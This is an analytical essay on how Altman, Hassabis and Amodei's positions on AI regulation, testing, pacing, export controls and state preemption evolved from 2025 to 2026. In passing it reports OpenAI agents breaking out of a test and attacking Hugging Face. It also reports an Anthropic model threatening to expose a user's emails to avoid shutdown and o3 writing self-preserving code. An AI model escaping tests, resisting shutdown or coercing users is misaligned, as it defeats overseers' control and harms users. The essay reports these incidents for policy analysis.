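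In July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed that the United States start alone rather than wait for other countries, with a body that could later become the model for international standards. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.

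The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above the body's thresholds would count as frontier, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test them for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that they deceived people or tried to get around their safeguards. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the US market. Weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt.

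That last stage is pre-release approval. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary", but he didn't specify who would decide that or on what evidence. The companies would fight hardest over those details, because a slowdown would cost them far more than a 30-day test.

Hassabis proposed limits on the companies' influence over the tests. Developers would help write the first ones, but the body would eventually keep its own secret tests so that nobody could train a model to pass them. The industry would supply most of the money, but he told Axios that independent experts should hold a majority on the board.

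Hassabis seems to have changed his approach because AI was moving too fast and because the US government had begun to intervene. In the 2024 article, he and Manyika trusted that human ingenuity would solve AI's problems "with enough time and care". In 2026 he still had that confidence, but he wrote that the field and society were not giving themselves the time. In June 2026 the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners, and released it to the public after testing with the Commerce Department. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

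By July 2026 officials had already shown that they would hold models back, so the companies could no longer count on releasing them without government approval. A written procedure with a 30-day limit was more predictable than a sudden order. Google therefore had less to lose from Hassabis's proposal than it would have had a year earlier, though that doesn't mean he was insincere. He wanted the body he proposed to be working before the end of the year.

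### Amodei's change of mind

Anthropic had asked for transparency rules in 2025, and in January 2026 Amodei still considered transparency legislation "the right place to start", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. By June he wanted much stricter regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to airplanes and asked for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

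Amodei's plan would require a qualified outside tester to examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tester would look at four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release. Amodei wanted the law to limit this power to those four dangers and to protect companies from political favoritism.

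Amodei's proposal is closer to Hassabis's than the comparison with two very different agencies suggests. Amodei was willing to let private organizations do the testing, as long as the government authorized and inspected them. However, the two men chose different triggers for the rules. With a computing threshold, a company knows before training starts whether the rules will apply to it, but the threshold can miss a small model with dangerous skills. Benchmarks can catch that model, but only after someone has built it.

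Amodei gave two explanations of why Anthropic had not asked for this earlier, and they don't quite fit together. He wrote that transparency had been the right approach at the time, because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take and a law written too soon might impose pointless duties while missing the real dangers. He also wrote that measures such as transparency rules and chip controls were "not enough" but had felt like "all that was possible". If political limits were the real reason, Anthropic had been asking for less than it thought the danger required.

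He wrote that the evidence had changed, and he gave most weight to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking skills convinced him that frontier models now mattered to national security. He complained that even the new government measures were at least a year behind the technology, and by that measure Anthropic's own 2025 requests were late too.

### The call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei went beyond testing and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. In January he had told the Davos audience that rivals abroad made this very hard. Now he thought that coordinated companies could slow down without losing America's lead.

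He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been progressing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had acted as what he called a "fanatically devoted collective". The attack did little damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better behaved group of agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

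His plan had three steps:

1. Companies would give outside evaluators lasting access to their offices and systems, much like that of an employee. Anthropic promised to do this at once, without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.
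3. The United States and other democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, despite the difficulty of checking that they kept to it.

He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023, when some researchers were calling for one. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so safety researchers would have had little use for the extra time. Studying them for this purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how AI goes wrong, so extra time would now be useful. The argument is reasonable if one accepts its premises, but it implies that a company should slow down only once its systems are dangerous enough for researchers to learn from.

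*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace. Altman and Musk backed the call, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026), and so did Hassabis. Endorsing it committed them to little, since the essay gave no number for how much anyone should slow down.

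Critics doubted that a leading company should set the terms. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. Anthropic had also suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on nuclear arms-control agreements. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told *Scientific American* that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down. He thought Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead".

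### Fourteen days

Amodei answered part of that criticism on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out what a federal law should contain. The law would require companies to assess the risks of their models and submit to outside testing and audits, with evaluators working inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and give the government a role in pacing frontier AI development as a whole.

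The speed limit was the newest idea. After training a more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. This would interrupt the loop that Amodei feared, in which each model immediately speeds up work on its successor, and would give people time to examine the new model. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of an Axios column, Amodei also suggested that the government be able to block training, not just releases. In June he had asked only for a power over releases. The attack on Hugging Face shows why the difference matters. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, so a regulator that could act only at release would have been too late.

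Amodei wrote that a company that followed the new law should still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Companies that accept regulation usually hope that compliance will protect them from such liability, so this was one of his larger concessions.

Anthropic didn't adopt the waiting period he recommended. It promised to wait 14 days as an experiment, and Amodei said the period might get longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) linked the shorter wait to investor pressure. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had earlier compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the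 frontier* (2026), he concluded that 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50.

Some arithmetic supports him. Häggström assumed, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic would build six more generations of Claude after self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said in September could greatly reduce the risk. The number of generations is a guess, and both delays would be shorter in practice because staff could keep working with older models. Still, by Amodei's own estimate of the time needed, the wait in the legal proposal is about right and the one Anthropic promised is far too short.

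Anthropic put off the main training run of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and Amodei said it would wait longer if he wasn't satisfied with its security by then. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it had helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those fixes are a benefit of slowing down, but they also suggest that a company that describes itself as careful had left many problems unfixed while working at its normal speed.

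### Altman and government testing

Altman's position on testing also changed, though he kept to voluntary arrangements for longer. Shortly before OpenAI released Astra, its first model to get the company's "critical" rating for hacking ability, he told Axios in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* that the Trump administration had reviewed the model. The process was voluntary, he said, "but we of course did it." He called the review productive and expected close work with government safety institutes in the US, Britain and elsewhere to become more important as models improved.

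This goes well beyond seeing no need for federal standards, but it falls short of the license he had proposed in 2023. A company can decline a voluntary review, though after what had happened to Anthropic's models in June, it is doubtful whether any developer could have freely refused this one. The public also cannot check what the review involved, because the White House did not plan to publish its framework.

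In the same interview, Altman said he had expected Congress to set up a "basic framework" after his 2023 testimony. He thought Congress had not done so because lawmakers found it hard to regulate the right things without slowing innovation. That explanation is incomplete, because Altman himself had warned a Senate committee in 2025 against policy that went too far.

After Amodei's September essay, Altman pledged that OpenAI would also host independent evaluators with employee-level access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that such access matters because many of the dangers depend on how a company uses and guards its models internally, while outside testers had mostly examined finished models from a distance. The research group recommended continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every three months.

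On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the assessors were good choices but that the agreements fell short of employee-level access. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. The agreements may be a first step towards that pledge, as Mowshowitz hoped.

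### What each leader now accepted

At the start of December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of their column, OpenAI's leaders now said that labs should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, as licensing does.

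| Leader | Position in 2025 | Accepted by December 2026 | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Against heavy-handed prior approval; saw no need for NIST standards | Voluntary government review; outside evaluators; a slower pace | Who would judge whether a lab had proved its safety measures |
| Hassabis | "Smart" international rules, with no detailed plan | A US body whose tests would become compulsory before release | Who could order a slowdown, and when |
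| Amodei | Transparency rules | Compulsory outside testing; power to block releases and training; a waiting period | When Anthropic would adopt the 60 to 90 days itself |

None of the three accepted a general halt. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

They also struggled to find a government that wanted the powers they were offering. When the companies first called for a slowdown, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that their warnings were meeting political intransigence in Washington. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found a "chilly reception" for the November proposals outside Anthropic, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called them regulatory capture. Congress had largely stalled on AI legislation,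 but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected that to change when Democrats took control of both chambers in January 2027. Any bill they passed could still meet resistance from the White House.

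## What did each company ask of the White House in March 2025?

In early 2025 the White House asked for advice on Trump's AI plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) invited anyone to suggest priorities, in at most 15 pages, by March 15. NITRD has posted 10,068 replies. Anthropic filed on March 6, and OpenAI and Google filed on March 13.

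The White House's request for input was slanted toward lighter regulation. Officials wanted to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding companies back, and they accused Biden's order of having done so. Their suggested topics included risks, regulation, safety standards and export controls, but not state laws, although respondents could raise any AI policy they liked. Any company that asked for preemption of state laws therefore did so on its own initiative.

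### OpenAI's exchange

OpenAI's filing was a 15-page letter from Chris Lehane, its vice president of global affairs. Lehane (2025) wrote that American companies were approaching AGI and that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake them by 2030. He cited R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January, as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking.

His first proposal was for the Commerce Department to run a single "front door" to the federal government for AI companies, perhaps by "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models by agreement with their developers. (The administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.) Companies that chose to take part would help the government keep track of AI's risks and capabilities, and could test their models at secure federal sites. In return, they would get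 classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection for the information they shared.

They would also get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security". Lehane's example was SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the previous September. In a Bloomberg interview republished by Insurance Journal, Lehane said part of the incentive to cooperate should be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff", which he expected to be much worse than a federal system. OpenAI's (2025) public summary of the letter mentioned the voluntary partnership and the burden of state laws, but not the protection from liability.

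There is a decent case for this exchange. Federal testers can use classified knowledge about weapons that no state agency has, and a company would deal with one expert office rather than many. Lehane also argued that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. That is true, but it is almost as true of a federal safety law, so it is really an argument for fewer rules.

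OpenAI's proposal was weak in that it would have replaced laws a company must obey with a program it could choose to join. Lehane did not say what standard a model would have to meet, whether the office could delay a dangerous one, or whether a company would lose its protection if it stopped cooperating. On the terms he described, a company could escape state safety rules by sharing its model, whatever the tests found. A bill in Congress might have filled these gaps, and Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need one. TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan* made the same point about the limits of an executive order. The White House could only promise to support such a law, which was still just a stated federal goal in mid-2026, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

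Lehane justified the request by citing "781 and counting" AI bills in the states. This number is a poor measure of the burden on OpenAI. *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*, which checked a similar figure later in the year, found that roughly 40% of the bills were not really about AI, and that roughly 90% of the rest set no specific requirements for developers. If the same proportions held for Lehane's 781, only about 47 would have set such requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, used a narrower definition in *The State of State AI* and counted 210 bills in 2025 that could affect private companies' AI, of which 20 passed. The exemption Lehane requested was also much narrower than the problem he described, since it covered only rules on frontier model security.

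The letter's most dramatic warning was about copyright. Lehane wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can train on any data they like and American companies cannot rely on fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

On chips, OpenAI wanted to keep the Diffusion Rule's three tiers but move many countries up. Lehane proposed opening Tier 1 to countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" and were unlikely to let chips leak to China, and limiting Tier 2 to countries with a record of letting restricted technology through. He also proposed abolishing the caps on how much computing power each country could buy. In the letter, he presented the plan as a sales strategy, with a "Total Addressable Market" of the whole world except China and its few allies.

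Lehane suggested security conditions for Tier 1 countries, such as a ban on Huawei chips in their data centers. He also suggested that the government could extend the controls on China to chips used for large-scale inference, which is the running of trained models. Anthropic had asked for much the same thing a week earlier, so the two companies agreed more about China than about other countries.

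### Google's complaint about risk

In its 12-page *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google wrote that AI policymaking had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" while often ignoring the harm done by misguided regulation, and it welcomed the change under Trump. This complaint is the part of the filing hardest to reconcile with the warnings of Google's own AI chief, Hassabis, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction and had warned about the AI race only a month before Google filed. Google left the complaint out of the summary on its blog.

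Google did not explain which risks it meant. It may have meant those covered by rules on bias or privacy, and later in the filing it took some severe dangers seriously. It wrote that progress towards AGI called for new federal work on national security, and it wanted the government to be able to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google has also described, in a report to the OECD, a safety framework that covers deceptive alignment, in which an AI system hides aims that its developers did not intend. But officials looking for reasons to deregulate could quote the complaint without mentioning any of this.

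Google wanted the administration to support federal preemption of state laws "that affect frontier AI models". This was a broad request, because a state law on chatbots for children or automated hiring could affect the frontier models on which companies build those products. OpenAI had limited its request to rules on model security and to companies that cooperated with the government, but Google set neither limit. Google wanted a unified national framework that protected national security and helped innovation, but it did not name any duty that the framework should place on developers.

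Google wanted the Commerce Department to create "voluntary technical evaluations" for major AI risks, and it proposed an international norm of "home government" testing. A developer would work with its own government on a few narrow tests, and other countries would accept the results. This would spare companies duplicate tests and keep sensitive knowledge about weapons in fewer hands. But a country that accepted American results would be relying on tests that Google wanted to keep voluntary. Google also thought governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. Sixteen months later, Hassabis proposed tests that every frontier model would eventually have to pass before release in the US.

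Google's position on liability is also hard to reconcile with Hassabis's fears, since misuse was one of the two dangers he named in April. The company argued that whoever has most control over a step should be responsible for it, and that developers should not be responsible when customers or end users misuse their models. This is sensible for ordinary products, since a developer often can't see what a customer has built. It is less convincing for weapons. A terrorist will not install safeguards, so it matters a great deal whether the developer did.

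On exports, Google complained that the Diffusion Rule placed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", a group that includes Google. Besides the 7% limit for any one Tier 2 country, a vetted American cloud company could put no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside Tier 1 countries (Winter-Levy, 2025, *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread*). Google did not mention that, in exchange, these companies could build in most of the world without a separate license for each project, a benefit Winter-Levy also described.

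OpenAI and Google were therefore objecting to different parts of the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, chips that went to a vetted American company did not count towards a country's cap. Abolishing the caps, as OpenAI wanted, would have done little for a vetted cloud company. In March, Google did not ask the administration to scrap the whole rule. It promised a fuller analysis by May 15, the deadline for public comments, but the administration dropped the rule before then.

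### Anthropic's forecast and its evidence

Anthropic (2025) organized its filing around the prediction that AI systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". These systems would be able to work alone for days or weeks and control laboratory equipment. In its public summary, Anthropic stated more firmly that it expected them in late 2026 or early 2027. OpenAI also told the White House that human-level AI was approaching, but it concluded that companies needed more freedom, while Anthropic concluded that the government should prepare "ambitious policy responses".

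Anthropic's most specific evidence of danger concerned its own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February. It told the White House that the model showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development, and that voluntary exercises with the American and British government institutes had validated this.

Anthropic had been more reassuring in the model's system card, the safety report it published at release. Its researchers had given participants 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans. Outside participants averaged 24% without Claude and 50% with it, and Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%.

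Claude had multiplied the scores by about 2.1. Anthropic's analysts had judged that an increase of up to 2.8 times kept the risk acceptable, and that a fivefold increase would add significant risk. Every plan still contained critical failures, and the new model did about as well on this test as its predecessor. The company concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold for the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3.

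Anthropic's filing to the White House included none of those qualifications, so an official reading it would not have learned that Anthropic considered the model safe to sell under its existing protections. But Anthropic had reason to worry about the trend. In the same system card, it reported that the model gave better advice on key steps, and it saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 protections. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with those protections as a precaution.

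OpenAI had similar evidence and left it out of its letter. About two weeks earlier, the company had written in its *Deep research system card* that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross that line soon. Lehane came closest to mentioning this with a passing reference to "cyber" and "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks. When he criticized DeepSeek for helping users do harm, his examples were identity fraud and the theft of intellectual property. Anthropic, by contrast, reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the intent was clearly malicious, though Anthropic did not think the model was capable enough to threaten national security.

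By July, OpenAI was treating its new ChatGPT Agent as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). The day that article appeared, Altman complained at the Federal Reserve that the world was not taking such warnings seriously. In March, OpenAI had missed a good opportunity to present its own findings to the office writing national AI policy.

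### Testing and chips in Anthropic's filing

Anthropic wanted the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, write tests for national security risks, and give federal testers the classified computers and expert staff to run them. It wrote that if there was evidence that AI posed critical national security risks, the law should require "developers like Anthropic" to test for them. But it thought the government first needed the capacity to gather and weigh that evidence.

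Anthropic went further than OpenAI or Google, neither of which accepted compulsory testing on any condition, but its commitment was still modest. It did not define a critical risk, say who would decide that the evidence was strong enough, or say whether its own biological findings counted. It also did not ask for any power to block a release. As Jones (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, the burden on Anthropic would have been small because the company already let the American and British governments test its models voluntarily. OpenAI had agreed to do the same. A legal duty would have mattered most for a developer that had made no such promise or wanted to withdraw from one.

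Anthropic's chip proposals were the strictest of the three. It asked for controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for sale to China within the existing limits, and called the chip's exemption a loophole. The H20 was weaker than the H100 for the first stage of training, but it had a lot of fast memory, which made it very good at generating text. Fast text generation had become more valuable for building models as well as running them, because in reinforcement learning developers train a model on the results of its many attempts at a problem, and a chip that generates text faster allows more attempts.

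Anthropic also wanted to lower the limit on license-free orders by Tier 2 buyers, which was 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million. These orders did not count toward the country caps, so thirty buyers in one country, each ordering just under the limit, could together import about 50,000 chips, as many as the country's entire ordinary allowance. Anthropic accepted that small orders had legitimate uses and left the choice of a new limit to the government committee that reviews buyers.

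Anthropic's third proposal would require countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. They would agree to match U.S. export controls, act against smuggling, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. Anthropic also asked for more money for the Commerce Department's export enforcers. Google wanted the enforcers to have adequate resources, but it also wanted faster licensing.

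Anthropic named the Diffusion Rule in two of these proposals, although Jones wrote that the company had not cited it. In one, Anthropic treated the rule as a foundation to build on, and in the other it asked for a tighter limit. This matched Amodei's public position. According to Winter-Levy, he and Matt Pottinger, a former Trump security official, had praised the rule's approach in the Wall Street Journal. In April Anthropic defended the rule at greater length in a separate comment.

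### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic wrote nothing about state AI laws in its filing, and they are not among the six subjects in its public summary. It mentioned state governments only to suggest that federal officials work with them to speed up permits for power plants and data centers. The filing's last pages cover government purchasing, surveys of how AI affects jobs, and a request that the administration "encourage" companies to share more about how they test and protect their models.

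Anthropic had room to discuss state laws, since it used only 10 of its 15 pages. A better explanation for its silence is that the officials hadn't mentioned them, but OpenAI and Google raised them anyway. Anthropic may have wanted to leave the states alone, or it may have seen no benefit in defending them to an administration that disliked regulation.

Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, its July response to the finished plan, said the company shared the administration's concern about an inconsistent patchwork of state laws and would ideally prefer a single national standard. But Anthropic opposed preventing states from protecting their citizens if the federal government failed to act. So by July it was not against preemption in principle, and it disagreed with the other two companies over what should come first. It had not stated this position in March, when two of its largest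 competitors were pressing the White House to override the states. Anthropic had also become firmer about transparency. In March it wanted the government to encourage disclosure, and by July it wanted leading developers held to "publicly-verifiable standards" for managing catastrophic risks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it described risk | Powerful AI possible by late 2026 or 2027; help with biological weapons; theft by adversaries | Mainly China overtaking the US; brief mention of cyber and weapons risks | Policy too focused on risk; some national security risks from frontier models |
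| Testing | Stronger federal testing, compulsory if evidence of critical risk appears | Voluntary, in return for legal protection | Voluntary, with results that other countries accept |
| State AI laws | Nothing | Preemption of frontier security rules for companies that cooperate | Preemption of laws that affect frontier models |
| Export controls | Control the H20; lower the 1,700-chip limit; require agreements with high-risk countries | Keep three tiers, widen Tier 1, end country caps; perhaps tighter controls on China | Lighter burden on US cloud companies; faster licensing |
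| Security | Classified channels with intelligence agencies; new standards for AI data centers | Threat intelligence for companies; security conditions for data centers abroad | More threat sharing; joint research on data center and chip security |

The three companies came closest to agreeing on security, probably because the government would do much of the work and the companies would benefit directly. Anthropic made the fullest case for it. It argued that stealing one frontier model would give an adversary the product of all the computing power that export controls were meant to deny it, so the controls were only as effective as the labs' security.

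None of the companies warned the White House that people might lose control of AI. The words "catastrophe" and "extinction" don't appear in any of the filings. Anthropic came closest when it asked for a study of the security measures that might become necessary to ensure "sufficient control" over highly independent models, as one item in a list about protecting laboratories from spies. Three weeks earlier, Amodei had said in a public statement on the Paris summit that AI systems might act dangerously on their own.

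The companies probably expected this audience to listen to arguments about China and weapons and to dismiss the rest as science fiction. Focusing on those arguments may have been good tactics, but it shaped what they requested. Testing for weapons skills, guarding model weights and restricting chips all protect against hostile people. They do much less to prevent a developer from losing control of its own system during a test, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

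## Where did each company stand on overriding state AI laws?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all said they preferred one national AI law to a different law in every state. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to block the state laws first and leave the national one for later. Google's lobbyists and Altman supported this, while Amodei opposed it. By October 2026 Anthropic was circulating its own bill to override some state laws, and safety advocates accused the company of offering too little in return.

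### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, two months after OpenAI and Google asked the White House to preempt state AI laws, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to the tax and spending bill that Trump called "big" and "beautiful". They added it at the last minute, according to ITPro's *A decade-long ban on AI laws is a “terrible idea”*. Under the moratorium, no state or local government could "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems.

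The moratorium went much further than either company's request in March, which had concerned frontier models. It covered nearly every subject on which a state might regulate AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* includes a warning from Data & Society, a research group, that the moratorium would block state rules on the algorithms landlords use to set rents and on AI-generated sexual images of people who hadn't consented. House Republicans proposed no federal rules to replace the state rules they wanted to block.

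Bellan (2025), in *US Senate removes controversial ‘AI moratorium’ from budget bill*, listed Altman among the Silicon Valley executives who favored the moratorium because they expected the states to create an unworkable patchwork of laws. This is weaker evidence than a signed filing, but it fits what OpenAI asked for in March and what Altman told the Senate in May about regulation going too far.

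Google worked for the moratorium in private. On June 18 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that lobbyists for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt it. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* reported that INCOMPAS, a trade association whose members include all four companies, was also lobbying for it. AppleInsider noted that none of the four would comment, leaving the head of INCOMPAS, former congressman Chip Pickering, to defend the plan as "the right policy at the right time".

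When Amodei came out against the moratorium, he was therefore opposing two of Anthropic's backers, Google and Amazon.

### Amodei's argument against a freeze

Amodei's June 5 guest essay in The New York Times, summarized in CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, opened with evidence from safety tests. In one, Anthropic's newest model threatened to expose a user's private emails unless the operator canceled a plan to shut the model down. Testers also found OpenAI's o3 writing code to preserve itself and Google's Gemini coming close to being able to help with cyberattacks. Amodei compared these exercises to wind tunnel tests of aircraft, which let engineers find defects before anyone flies. But the AI companies were publishing their results voluntarily, with no federal law requiring it.

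He then called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" because AI was changing too fast. He believed that AI systems could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off".

He also argued that if Congress stopped the states without a clear plan of its own, the country would get "the worst of both worlds", because states could not act and there would be no national policy as a backstop.

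So he wanted a federal transparency rule first. Congress and the White House would require developers of the most capable models to publish how they test them, reduce the risks, and decide that a model is ready for release. Until then, states could pass narrow disclosure laws written to give way to a future federal standard. Once Congress acted, federal law could override the state rules.

His point about speed is the weaker of the two main arguments. It is an objection to a ten-year moratorium, and senators soon proposed five years instead. It also counts against state laws, since a state legislature can fall behind the technology as easily as Congress can. The point about the gap is much harder to answer because it applies to a moratorium of any length.

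Amodei's proposed transparency rule would have cost Anthropic little, since the company already published most of what the rule would require. The same was largely true of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had their own safety frameworks. If those two companies preferred the moratorium to Amodei's plan, their own compliance costs were probably not the main reason.

### The Senate removes it

Senators had to change the moratorium to keep it in the bill because they were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Its Byrd Rule bars provisions that are mainly about policy rather than money. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of funding, so that a state that wanted a share of new federal broadband money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium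 from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put that money at $500 million. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, accepted this version.

Opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws and disliked putting popular internet grants at risk, Axios (2025) reported. California Democrats in the House raised the same objection as Amodei, complaining in a letter published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025) that the moratorium would stop states from enforcing their safeguards "without any meaningful federal alternative".

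Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried that the moratorium would block state laws protecting children online, agreed with Cruz on a compromise that would have shortened it to five years and exempted some state laws. She then abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1, 2025. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

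Senators disliked preemption less than the margin suggests. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the moratorium failed because of how its supporters had shaped it to fit the reconciliation rules, not because almost every senator opposed a ban on state AI laws. That seems right, since once Blackburn had withdrawn her support and the moratorium had no chance of passing, a senator who liked the idea gained nothing by voting for it. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption.

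Amodei also probably deserves little credit for the result, because the objections that moved Republicans were about children, broadband and states' rights, and he had written mostly about the dangers of powerful AI.

### Was there a good case for preemption?

The supporters' most practical argument was about compliance costs. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who heads his firm's AI practice, warned that AI companies could face 50 different safety standards, each with its own reporting rules and agencies. He also warned that California might set policy for the whole country because so many of the companies are there.

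Most of this burden was still hypothetical in 2025, because Roberts, like OpenAI, was counting bills, not laws. Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) that the complaint "rings hollow" because makers of cars, toys, food and drugs cope with local regulation, and AI companies already comply with much stricter European rules. Cars are a poor example, though, because Washington sets safety standards for new cars and generally bars states from setting different ones. The AI companies said they wanted the same arrangement, but the moratorium would have come without federal standards.

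Supporters also argued that a patchwork of state laws hurts start-ups most, since a small firm can't hire lawyers to help it comply in every state. This is a fair point about laws on hiring software or chatbots, which many small firms build, but a weak one about laws on catastrophic risk. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and lawmakers can exempt everyone else. A moratorium that covered both kinds of law let frontier developers benefit from an argument that applied mainly to start-ups.

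Another argument for overriding state laws was national security. Roberts thought states were badly equipped to regulate a technology bound up with defense and foreign affairs, as Google had argued in March. ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025) called the Senate vote a major setback in the race with China. The federal government's expertise on weapons is a reason for Congress to write a safety law, but it doesn't explain why the country would be safer with no such law at any level while Congress decided what to do.

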